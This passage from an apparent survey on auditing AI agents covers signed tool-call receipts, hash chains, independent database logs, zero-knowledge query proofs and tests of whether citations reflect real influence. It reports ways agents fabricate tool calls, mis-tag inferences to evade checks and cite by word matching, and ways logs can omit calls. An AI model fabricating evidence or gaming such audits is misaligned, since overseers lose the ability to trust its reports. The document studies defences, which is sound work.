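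Wang and colleagues also grade how well a trace is protected. It may be only logged, tamper-evident (later changes leave detectable signs) or attested (trusted hardware or an outside party vouches for it). They found no mention of tamper-evident, signed or attested traces in the published descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared. A system may still have protection that its developers didn't describe.

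Dai and colleagues checked the source code of sixteen agent frameworks to see whether any kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. None did. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen had nothing comparable. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A second model, from another vendor, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the other.

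### A receipt, field by field

A receipt is a signed record of one tool call, made outside the model. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that produces one for every call. The model only requests the call. The runtime, the software that executes calls, then runs it, signs a receipt with a key that the model never sees, and stores the receipt. Finally, it gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. For step 2 of the Drug A run, the receipt would look like this:

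| Field | Value for step 2 | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | r2 | Whether a receipt that the reply cites exists |
| Tool name | List what a drug inhibits | Which operation ran |
| Input hash | SHA-256 of the arguments | Whether the trace has the right argument |
| Output hash | SHA-256 of the raw output | Whether the trace has the right result |
| Result count | 1 | Counts and absence claims in the reply |
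| Facts | Protein: Protein P | Names and values in the reply |
| Time and duration | 10:02:12, 150 ms | The order of the calls |
| Signature | A code computed with the secret key | Whether anyone without the key has changed the signed fields |

The signature is an HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key as well as on the message:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, key)

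A model can write "receipt r9 shows that Drug A was tested in Trial T2" even if the runtime has no receipt r9, but the model can't sign one. Signed receipts also expose a changed argument that replay misses. If the trace records "Drug A" in step 2 but the agent actually asked about Drug B, the hash of "Drug A" won't match the input hash in the receipt.

As printed, the formula leaves out the result count and the facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Someone who can edit stored receipts could therefore change a count from 2 to 1 and the signature would still verify. An auditor with the raw output could catch this by checking the output against its hash and recounting the rows, but signing every field would be simpler.

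A graph receipt also needs the hash of the snapshot, and it should contain the full arguments and result, not just their hashes. Nobody can recover a result from its hash, and comparing hashes shows only whether two results are identical. If the database returned the same two drugs in a different order, the hash would change, and an auditor with only the hash couldn't tell this harmless difference from a wrong result.

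### Checking a reply against its receipts

NabaOS instructs the model to tag each claim in its reply with the kind of evidence behind it and the receipt it relies on. The kinds, which Basu adapted from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, are direct tool output, inference, comparison, an outside source, absence and no evidence. A program checks each claim according to its tag. For tool output, it verifies the receipt's signature and compares the claim's counts and facts with the receipt. For an inference, it checks that the premises are in the receipts. For a claim of absence, it checks that the cited call returned nothing.

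In the Drug A reply, whether "Drug A treats Disease D" passes would depend on its tag. If the claim is tagged as tool output, it fails because no receipt contains that link. If it is tagged as an inference, it passes if its premises exist, and the user sees it marked as the agent's own conclusion.

The rule for absence claims doesn't fit the claim "No other drug in the graph inhibits Protein P". The right query lists the protein's inhibitors and returns Drug A even if the claim is true, so the count is never zero. The rule also has a second problem, which is that an empty result from an unrelated query would satisfy it unless the program also compared the query with the claim.

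Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 invented scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. A third had no planted errors, and the rest had errors of six kinds, with 200 cases of each.

| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The reply refers to a call that never ran | 94.2% |
| It claims that nothing was found, though the call returned results | 91.3% |
| It gives a wrong name or value | 89.1% |
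| It gives a wrong count | 87.6% |
| It presents an inference as tool output | 82.3% |
| It cites a web page that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios and added less than 15 milliseconds to each response. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging any differences caught 45% of the errors, raised false alarms on 12% of the clean scenarios, and took three to five seconds.

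These figures are best read as approximate. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but each kind had the same number of cases, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87.2%. The six rates are presumably averages over repeated runs, because a single run with 200 cases of each kind would give multiples of half a percentage point, and none of the rates is one.

The test conditions also favoured receipts. The tools were simulated, and Basu planted the errors by editing correct replies, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". Receipts are designed to catch such mismatches. Basu acknowledges that they are less likely to catch a paraphrase that subtly distorts the tool's output.

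NabaOS also depends on the model to tag its own claims. About 92% of Claude's responses included the tags, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for open-weight models. The program treats an untagged response as having no evidence. A model that tagged every inference as tool output would evade part of the check. The program can detect fabricated calls, wrong counts and false absence claims even without honest tags, because it can compare the reply directly with the receipts.

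Another weakness is that HMAC uses the same key to sign and to verify, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. The agent's operator could sign a receipt for a call that never took place. An outside auditor would have to either accept the operator's own verification or get a copy of the key, and once both had the key, a valid signature wouldn't show which of them had made the receipt. A shared key is good enough for catching a model's mistakes, which is what NabaOS is meant for, but it doesn't protect against forgery by the operator.

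### Public keys and a separate process

A public-key signature solves the auditor's half of this problem. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to verify signatures but not to make them. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) uses such signatures for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A separate program, the proxy, passes requests and responses between the agent and each tool server and signs a receipt for each call. The private key stays in the proxy's process, so a compromised agent or tool server can't use it. If the key is in a file on the same machine, the proxy needs its own user account so that other programs can't read the file.

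Maxwell's receipts contain the full arguments and two facts that NabaOS's lack: whether the call executed and whether it succeeded. These facts matter when an agent claims that something is absent from the graph. If the database rejects a query because the agent misspelled a relation, the agent gets no rows, but that doesn't show whether the graph contains any matching data.

The proxy also arranges the receipts in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Anyone who holds that hash can confirm that a receipt is in a log of 1,000 by checking about ten hashes, without seeing the other receipts. In Maxwell's tests, the log rejected all 200 altered receipts, and the proxy recorded the right outcome for all 40 calls in a test that included errors, rejected requests and crashes.

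Epistemic Guard's second part, which compares the agent's reply with the receipts, is much less reliable. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported replies but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. Six of those false alarms involved tool names it didn't recognise, such as "execute_sql". It also checks only for claims that the agent did something, such as sending an email. A reply that states "Drug A inhibits Protein P" would pass without any receipt, so only the signed receipts are useful for auditing answers from a graph.

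Even this setup leaves two gaps. The proxy records only the traffic that passes through it, so an agent that can also run shell commands or open its own web connections could query the database without leaving a receipt. And because a receipt records whatever the tool server returned, a wrong answer from a faulty server will still have a validly signed receipt.

The operator who runs the proxy also holds the private key, so they can still sign an invented call. It would be safer for the people who run the graph's database to sign each response with their own key. The agent's operator then couldn't forge an entry, just as a computer in PeerReview can't log a message that nobody sent it.

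### Proofs that don't rely on the operator

Cryptography can also remove the need to trust the signer. A zero-knowledge proof shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. *VerfGraph* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that produces such proofs for graph queries. The graph's owner publishes a commitment, a short digest that fixes the contents of the graph without revealing them. For each query, the owner returns the answer with a proof that it is correct and complete for the committed graph. The verifier doesn't need to see the graph or repeat the query.

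Counting shows how this works. Suppose the owner of snapshot 12 claims that exactly two drugs inhibit Protein P. Let A be the list of proteins at the end of each "inhibits" link, with every protein encoded as a number. Let B be the list of distinct proteins and C the claimed count for each. After the owner has committed to these lists, the proof system generates a random number β and checks that

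Σ 1 ÷ (β + A[i]) = Σ C[j] ÷ (β + B[j])

In snapshot 12, both entries in A are Protein P, which has some number p. The left side is 1/(β + p) + 1/(β + p), and a claimed count of 2 makes the right side 2/(β + p), so the equation holds. If the owner hid Drug B and claimed a count of 1, the check would fail, because the commitment fixes the links and the left side would still have two terms. With longer lists, a wrong count could satisfy the equation for a few values of β, but the chance of drawing one is negligible. The proteins in B must also be in strictly ascending order, which stops the owner from listing Protein P twice with a count of 1 each time. Every count must be nonzero, which stops the owner from adding a protein that no drug inhibits.

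A proof of this kind could let an auditor check counts and absence claims without access to the graph, such as when the graph is confidential. Like a replay, it shows that the graph returns this result.

Ma and colleagues tested VerfGraph with nine queries on a simulated social network, with 60,000 to 240,000 rows in each query's main table. Making a proof took 0.3 to 9.9 seconds on a 24-processor server, and checking one took 15 to 29 milliseconds. They also compared it with an earlier system from *Zero-Knowledge Verifiable Graph Query Evaluation via Expansion-Centric Operator Decomposition* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025). On the slowest query that both systems could run, VerfGraph took 6.7 seconds at the largest size, while the earlier system took 330 seconds. But VerfGraph's time and memory both roughly double when the number of rows doubles. If that trend held, the same query on 240 million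 rows would take almost two hours and about six terabytes of memory.

Proving that a language model ran as stated takes more computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier proof system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the small model Llama-2-7B. *Sable* (2026) cuts the proving time per parameter and token by a factor of 40 to 64, partly because it uses a faster processor. A model with 32 billion parameters would then need roughly 15 to 25 seconds per 1,000 tokens, but Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) took 99.74 seconds to prove a complete run of a coding assistant and 0.28 seconds to check the proof.

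Basu rejects zero-knowledge proofs for interactive agents partly because they take minutes per query. That is still nearly true of proofs for whole agent runs, but not of proofs for queries on a modest graph. *VET Your Agent* (2025) recommends compact proofs for an agent's local tools rather than for models with billions of parameters, and a graph lookup is one such tool.

Basu's other objection, which doesn't depend on speed, is that a model can run exactly as specified and still produce a false statement. A proof of the Drug A run would show that this model, given this prompt, wrote "it treats that disease", but it wouldn't support the claim. A proof of the graph query wouldn't support it either, because no query returned that link. Such a proof also doesn't show that the agent made the query, since the graph's owner can prove the answer to any query at any time.

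### Hash chains and missing entries

Signatures protect single entries, and hash chains like PeerReview's protect their order. Suppose the runtime chains the three steps of the Drug A trace and sends the last hash to the user with the reply. If somebody later changes "Protein P" to "Protein Q" in step 2, the recomputed last hash won't match the user's copy. If nobody else holds a copy of the last hash, whoever controls the log can recompute the chain after the edit, and it will verify.

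*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks records on a four-level scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. In the paper's measurements, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds.

This scale measures integrity, which means that recorded entries haven't changed since they were written. Nian and colleagues score completeness separately, as the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. They also score how many of the necessary fields each entry contains. A log that records every database call but omits the arguments scores well on completeness but badly on fields, and an auditor couldn't replay the calls.

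The deleted call from the Drug A run shows why integrity checks aren't enough. After step 3, the agent listed the drugs that inhibit Protein P and got Drug A and Drug B. If somebody deletes the entry for this call afterwards, the last hash no longer matches the user's copy. But if the runtime never writes the entry, it computes the chain over three steps and sends the third hash to the user. Every signature and hash is then valid, but the record lacks the call that refutes the agent's claim.

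### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that this gap is unavoidable when the only evidence is the operator's own log. The proof concerns claims that every action of some kind followed a rule. Before anybody looks at a record, the parties have to fix the rule, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and how to decide. For example, take the claim "No query in this run returned Drug B". There are three possible verdicts:

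- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one query returned Drug B.
- **Supported:** the records show that they cover every query, and none returned Drug B.
- **Undecidable:** neither is the case, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

In one possible run, the agent makes only the three calls in the trace. In another, it also lists the inhibitors of Protein P and gets Drug A and Drug B, but the runtime leaves that call out. The operator's log, signatures and hashes are identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only this log has to give both runs the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second run and "contradicted" for the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Giving the last hash to an outsider doesn't change this, because the hash covers the same three entries in both runs.

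Zhao and colleagues assume that the operator may omit actions but never invents any. This makes the result stronger, since even an operator who records nothing false can't show that the log is complete. The result holds only if a forbidden action can take place without appearing in any independent record. If every query has to go through a server that someone else runs and logs, that condition fails, and "supported" becomes possible.

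Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting one. A single authentic record of a query that returned Drug B is enough to contradict it, even if the rest of the log is missing. How complete the log must be also depends on the claim. One entry is enough to support "Drug A inhibits Protein P", whatever else the agent looked up, but an auditor needs a complete record to establish that the agent saw nothing that contradicted its answer.

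### Twenty-eight false records

Zhao and colleagues cite a test by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain failed in this way. The test added a hash chain to the records that aider, a program for running coding agents, keeps of its own runs, and then made aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the chain's verification.

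They also kept a log outside aider, and comparing it with aider's record exposed all 28 faults. This test was easy because the researchers already knew what was false. The chain could not have caught any of the faults, because the false content was already there when the program computed the hashes. Their later test on new runs found nearly all the alterations and is better evidence of how well the outside log works.

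The outside log records both the traffic between the agent software and the model, and the processes and file changes in the agent's environment. Dai and colleagues showed why it needs both. In 14 runs, they set up any failing test output to be changed to a pass before it reached the model or the record. In the 11 runs that had a failing result to change, the traffic log contained the same false output as the record. The environment log revealed the change in all 11 because it had the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded.

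Whoever runs the outside log can falsify it too. As a check, Dai and colleagues asked the model's provider for its stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched their log byte for byte. If no outsider holds a copy, comparing the records can still reveal bugs and careless edits, but it can't expose an operator who rewrites both records.

### The database's query log

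For an agent that reads from a knowledge graph, the natural second record is the query log of the database server. Every lookup has to reach the server, and the server can write down each query without the agent's involvement. For the Drug A run with the missing call, the comparison would look like this:

| Query in the server's log | Rows returned | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Drug A | 1 | Step 1 |
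| List what Drug A inhibits | 1 | Step 2 |
| List the diseases associated with Protein P | 1 | Step 3 |
| List the drugs that inhibit Protein P | 2 | None |

The last row shows the omission, while an invented entry would have no matching query. Some tools send several queries for one call, so the auditor also needs to know which queries each tool sends.

The comparison works only with some preparation. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case about an agent that sends emails. One email has no identifier linking it to the other records, and the server's log for that hour has been lost, so the verdict on it is undecidable. In another part of the case, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail server shows four. Other people use the same account, so nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth.

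To avoid these problems, the agent should have its own database account and attach the run's identifier to every query. The server should log a hash of each result as well as the query, because the query text alone can't show that someone changed "Protein P" to "Protein Q" in the result recorded in the trace. The operator should also switch off or log any cache between the agent and the server. Otherwise, a real lookup answered from the cache will be missing from the server's log and look fabricated.

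The server's log covers only what the server received and returned. Faulty software could change "Protein P" to "Protein Q" on the way to the model. If the trace records the altered result, comparing it with the server's hash will reveal the change. But if the software alters only the copy that the model reads, the trace and the server's log will agree, and the auditor will need a record of the model's input, such as the provider's copy, to detect the change. If the agent also searches the web or a local copy of the graph, those lookups need a separate record.

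Independence also depends on who runs the server. When the same team controls the agent and the database, it can edit both logs. A separate data team is better, and an outside host is better still if the auditor can get the log. Queries can reveal what a company is researching, so Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record keep only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on access and storage time.

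### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to make possible "the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". According to Zhao and colleagues, this requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Whether an agent that answers questions from a graph counts as high-risk depends on its use.

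Zhao and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Technical standards may supply some of these details, but the European and international standards on AI logging were still awaiting final approval in September 2026. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident audit records for agents. But its minimum list of fields includes the requested action without the arguments that determine its effect, so a log could meet the minimum and still leave an auditor unable to replay a single query. When a vendor says its logs are tamper-proof, Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask which record the agent doesn't write itself and whether an auditor can get it.

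## Whether the recorded retrievals produced the answer

Suppose the Drug A trace passes every check so far. The database's own log contains the same three queries, a replay returns the same results, and step 3 supports the claim that Protein P is associated with Disease D. The model may still have produced the claim from its training data and cited step 3 because it matched. In that case, the agent would have written the same sentence even if the graph had returned nothing.

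### Influence and support

A retrieved item influenced the answer if the answer would have been different without it. An auditor tests this by removing the item and running the model again. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it led the model to produce it. A source that supports a statement does so whichever model made it, but its influence depends on the model, because one may rely on the retrieved item where another relies on memory.

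Worledge and colleagues applied the idea of contributive sources to training documents. In *ContextCite* (2024), Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues applied it to the text in a model's prompt, which includes an agent's retrieved results.

A result can also influence a claim without supporting it. The claim that Drug A treats Disease D has no support in the trace, but it may be a misreading of steps 2 and 3. The auditor can test this by removing the link between the protein and the disease. If the claim disappears from the reply, the agent probably inferred it from that link. If the claim stays, it probably came from memory.

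Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees. The output looks the same as if the model had used the document, as with the answer "Paris" in Afendulev and colleagues' tests.

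### When support is enough

Support is enough for a user who only wants to know whether the graph contains what the agent claims. The user can read the triple and doesn't need to know how the model came to write the sentence. Similarly, a lawyer who checks a generated document against local law needs the relevant statutes, even if the model never read them.

Whether the retrievals influenced the answer matters when an auditor wants to predict the agent's later answers. Once snapshot 13 drops the link between Protein P and Disease D, an agent that relies on the graph will stop making the claim, but an agent that answers from memory may keep making it. An agent that answers from memory may also do badly on a company's unpublished drugs, even if all its answers about well-known drugs had support.

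The distinction between sources that support a statement and sources that influenced it also matters when an auditor is looking for the cause of an error. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, a search for supporting sources may find nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a search for influential sources would find the passage the model misread.

### Citations that follow the wording

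Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources. After the model answered a question from retrieved documents, they copied a short phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens, into another document and asked again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" supports no claim on its own, so a model that cites by meaning should ignore it. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was random and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

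Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and stricter scoring. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

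The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% of claims on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did about as badly. The test could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more.

Khan and Bhuyan also show why such a test needs a control. In one version, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, which looks alarming. But without the planted words it had cited the passage in every case, because that was how they had chosen it. They therefore subtract the rate without the change from the rate with it:

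effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

These results show that models place citations partly by matching words, but not that the answers came from memory. The model may well have read Ledger's name in the right article and then cited the wrong one. To find out where an answer came from, an auditor has to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes.

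### Removing results from the prompt

If the trace includes the full prompt from which the model wrote its answer, the auditor can delete one result and have the model answer again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the effect of a deletion by how much it lowers the probability of the original answer. Deleting one sentence at a time requires a run for every sentence and can miss duplicates, because if two sentences state the same fact, the model can still give the same answer when either one is deleted. Their method, ContextCite, instead deletes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight. Some of the sets include both duplicates, so both receive some weight. In one example, 32 deletions were enough to analyse a text of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the answer.

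Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, had no access to the model's probabilities, so they compared the outputs. Their score for a document is

influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the citations)

Both changes run from 0, for identical outputs, to 1, for outputs with nothing in common. Each document then gets one of four labels:

| | High influence | Low influence |
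|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| **Not cited** | Uncited influential | Low influence |

In their worked example, Faizan and Alharthi asked a model whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly replied that both were American and cited the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. But when they removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time, only one of the cited documents counted as influential, along with seven that the model hadn't cited. They call this mismatch the citation-influence gap.

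The example is weaker evidence than it looks. The cutoff for high influence is normally the median score of the documents for that question, so about half of them count as influential by design. The average score in this example was 0.97 and no score can exceed 1, so even the cited document with "low" influence must have scored at least 0.65. Because the score compares words, it also counts rephrasing as influence. "Yes, both were American" and "They shared a nationality" have no words in common, so the score would treat them as completely different answers. Worledge and colleagues suggest comparing meanings instead, so that "3,475 kilometers" and "3,475,000 meters" count as the same answer.

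Faizan and Alharthi prove that if removing a document changes the answer, the document had some effect on the model. Suppose the model always picks the most probable next word and, on the full prompt, gives each word it picks a probability of at least 1 − ε. Then at the first word that differs, the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities with and without the document (a standard measure of how far apart they are) is at least 2(½ − ε)². With ε = 0.1, that is 0.32. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the document had no influence, because removing it could lower a word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and the model would still choose that word.

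ProvenAI also ran on 7,405 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark. The model answered 53.53% of them correctly, and its citations scored 71.55% for agreement with the benchmark's list of supporting documents. Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal tests here because they would have required running the model about 11 times per question. The evidence for the citation-influence gap therefore comes only from the question about the two directors.

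Deleting a result from an agent's trace may not remove the information. If an auditor deletes "Protein P" from the result of step 2 in the Drug A run, the name still appears in the prompt as the argument of step 3, and the model can guess what step 2 returned. The auditor has to delete every later mention as well, or replace the protein with another one throughout the trace and check whether the reply changes to match.

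### Removing entities from the graph

Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, removed evidence from the graph itself and let the agent search again. They chose 30 questions from the 2WikiMultiHopQA benchmark, each needing at least two facts, and built a graph of 1,815 entities and 1,692 relationships from the accompanying paragraphs. The agent, running on Mistral-Small-4-119B, could search for entities, list their neighbours and read the passages linked to them. They excluded the five questions that the model answered correctly without the graph, which left 25.

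The experiment compared three versions of the agent. The free agent could cite anything. The visited-only agent had its answer rejected if it cited an entity it hadn't visited, and the evidence-first agent had to submit valid evidence before it could answer. On average, the agents visited 10 to 12 entities per question and cited about two.

For each question, Terrenzi and colleagues noted which entities the agent had cited and which it had only visited. They then altered the graph and started a new run. The table gives the percentage of the 25 questions that each agent answered correctly.

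| Graph | Free | Evidence-first | Visited-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76 | 80 | 72 |
| Without the cited entities | 36 | 32 | 40 |
| Without as many random uncited items | 84 | 76 | 80 |
| Only the cited entities | 68 | 28 | 24 |
| All entities, but passages only for the cited ones | 72 | 60 | 64 |
| Without the visited but uncited entities | 68 | 68 | 60 |
| With the text and details of those entities hidden | 72 | 60 | 52 |

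Removing the cited entities tests whether they were necessary. The free agent's accuracy fell from 76% to 36%, so the citations pointed to evidence it needed. It still answered nine questions correctly, although the model had failed on all 25 without a graph. Other entities or passages probably contained some of the same facts, so an answer that stays correct after a removal may still have depended on the graph.

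Keeping only the cited entities tests whether they were sufficient. They nearly were for the free agent, whose accuracy fell only from 76% to 68%. The visited-only agent fell from 72% to 24%, and the evidence-first agent from 80% to 28%. Both recovered to at least 60% when they could again see the other entities and their links, even without the passages. Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that the agents use the surrounding graph to navigate to the evidence. The stricter rules might also have made it harder for these two agents to answer from a nearly empty graph, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

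In the Drug A run, an agent might cite the drug and the disease but not Protein P, which connects them. Without Protein P, the agent would have no path from the drug to the disease. The citations leave out most of what the agent visited, so an auditor who wants to explain the answer needs the whole runtime trace.

With 25 questions, each question accounts for four percentage points. After the cited entities were removed, the free agent got 13 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and three right that it had previously answered wrongly. If each of these 16 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the drop is probably real. When only the cited entities remained, the free agent lost five questions and gained three, which could easily be chance. The visited-only agent lost 13 and gained one, which would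 happen by chance about 0.2% of the time.

The evidence about visited but uncited entities is much weaker. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, but each drop was small enough to be due to chance, and all six used the same 25 questions. The experiment also used one model and a small graph built around the questions. It shows that these effects can occur, but the percentages may be very different on a graph with millions of entities.

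### When the agent takes a different path

The main objection to removing part of the graph is that the agent may take a different path. If Protein P disappears from snapshot 12, step 2 returns nothing, and the agent may try other tools, reach its limit on calls or give up. A wrong answer might then come from this disruption rather than from the missing fact.

To check whether the accuracy drop came from shrinking the graph, Terrenzi and colleagues removed the same number of random uncited items. The free agent's accuracy was 84% after that removal, compared with 36% without the cited entities, so the smaller graph doesn't explain the drop. The random removals still changed 30.7% of the free agent's answers, while removing the cited entities changed 76%. Only the difference, about 45 points, is evidence of an effect specific to the cited entities.

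One weakness of this control is that a random item is unlikely to lie on the agent's path, so removing it may cause no disruption. A better control would remove entities that are in the same part of the graph as the cited ones and have as many links. It is also unclear how similar the two removals were, because Terrenzi and colleagues describe the random items as text passages in one place and as entities in another.

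Removing entities that the agent visited in its first run but did not cite comes closer to that. For the free agent, removing about ten of these per question lowered accuracy by only eight points, while removing the two or so cited entities lowered it by 40. Disrupting the agent's path therefore probably doesn't explain most of the 40-point drop by itself, although cited entities may also be harder to work around.

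Deleting a result from the prompt avoids the problem, because the agent makes no new calls. But this test can't show whether the result led the agent to its later searches, so an auditor who wants to explain the whole run needs both tests.

Agents also behave differently from run to run when nothing has changed. Khatchadourian's two newer agents followed their most common sequence of calls and results in only about half of their runs. An auditor should therefore run the agent several times on both the unchanged graph and the altered one. If the claim that Drug A treats Disease D appears in nine of ten runs with the link between protein and disease, and in eight of ten without it, the link had little or no measurable influence, even if the claim disappeared the first time the auditor removed the link.

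### The smallest part that gives the same answer

Instead of asking what an answer needs, an auditor can look for a small part of the evidence that is enough to reproduce it. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, call such a part verifiable provenance. If a model L answers question Q from a text T, a selection P of sentences from T is verifiable provenance when

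L(P, Q) is equivalent to L(T, Q)

A set of sentences P is minimal if removing any one of them changes the answer. The BLIP system divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. In its simplest version, it adds blocks until the model gives the original answer again, then deletes sentences as long as the answer stays the same. With the recommended settings, BLIP cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question, and the sentences it selected made up about 3% to 11% of the text.

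Asking the model which sentences it used is less reliable than using BLIP. On five sets of questions, the sentences that GPT-4o listed reproduced its answer 74% of the time on average, compared with 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. The sentences BLIP selects always reproduce the answer, because BLIP checks this before returning them.

That guarantee is about the model, and a person may need different evidence. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The number 3 alone has the same average, so it is minimal verifiable provenance, but nobody could use it to check the calculation. In another example, a model gives a paper's publication year. A sentence from the paper's reference list reproduces the answer because it contains the same year, but the sentence refers to a different paper. If the original answer is wrong, BLIP finds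 a passage that reproduces the wrong answer.

BLIP's selections are often useful. On questions about tables where the researchers knew which rows were relevant, its selection always included those rows, and in at least 96% of cases it included nothing else. Eight people who used BLIP to check answers about police, legal, scientific and financial documents rated its evidence 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for passages found by similarity search. They judged that BLIP's evidence contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. One selection, however, named a reporting officer under "use of force details" without making clear whether that officer had used force.

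Verifiable provenance also doesn't show that the evidence influenced the answer. A model that knows an answer from memory may give it when shown any sentence, or none, and every such selection meets the definition. An auditor should therefore first ask the question without evidence, as Terrenzi and colleagues did.

### Right answers from the wrong query

An agent can get a correct answer from the wrong retrieval, as in the query about the publisher of *Labyrinth*. Suppose a user asks which protein the drug in Trial T1 inhibits. The drug is Drug A, but the agent mistakenly looks up Drug B and reports Protein P. The answer is correct because both drugs inhibit that protein. Removing the link between Drug B and Protein P would probably change the answer, so the retrieval influenced it, even though that link has nothing to do with the question.

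Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, measured how often this kind of thing happens when a model writes SQL queries for ordinary databases. Their measure, the CAIT rate (for "correct answer, invalid trace"), is

CAIT = (correct answers whose trace fails the checks) ÷ (all correct answers)

Claude Haiku 4.5 was given 100 questions from the BIRD Mini-Dev benchmark under three prompts. A program compared the tables, joins, filters and other operations in each query with those in a reference query. It also checked that the query ran and that the answer followed from it.

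| Prompt | Correct answers | With an invalid trace | CAIT rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the query | 20 | 11 | 55.0% | 31.5–76.9% |
| Summarise the steps first | 22 | 13 | 59.1% | 36.4–79.3% |
| Write a structured plan first | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 25.6–67.2% |

The intervals in the table overlap too much to show which prompt is best. The rates also include some good queries, because the program flags a query when it can't establish that two different-looking queries are equivalent. Dutta and Moharir therefore warn against reading the CAIT rate as the share of correct answers that came from wrong queries.

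The program seems to miss errors too. With the first prompt, traces that passed the checks were only slightly more likely to give the correct answer than traces that failed. Nine of the 39 that passed gave the correct answer (23%), compared with 11 of the 61 that failed (18%).

An auditor can detect a lucky match more directly by changing the data, and Dutta and Moharir mention earlier work that tests SQL queries on several versions of a database. For the question about Trial T1, an auditor could copy snapshot 12 and edit the copy so that Drug A inhibits Protein Q instead of Protein P. A query that finds the drug through the trial would then return Protein Q, while the agent's lookup of Drug B would still return Protein P.

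## When the trace is sound and the graph is wrong

Suppose snapshot 12 contains a triple linking Protein P to Disease D, but the two are unrelated. Step 3 of the Drug A trace still returns Disease D, and so does every replay, because the same call on the same snapshot gives the same result. The trace is genuine and supports the claim, and the result may well have influenced the reply, but the claim is false. Anything derived from the triple may also be false, since Wang and Wu's proof that derived facts are true assumes that the stored triples are true.

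An auditor has to look outside the snapshot to find such a mistake, and where to look depends on how it got in.

### Extraction errors

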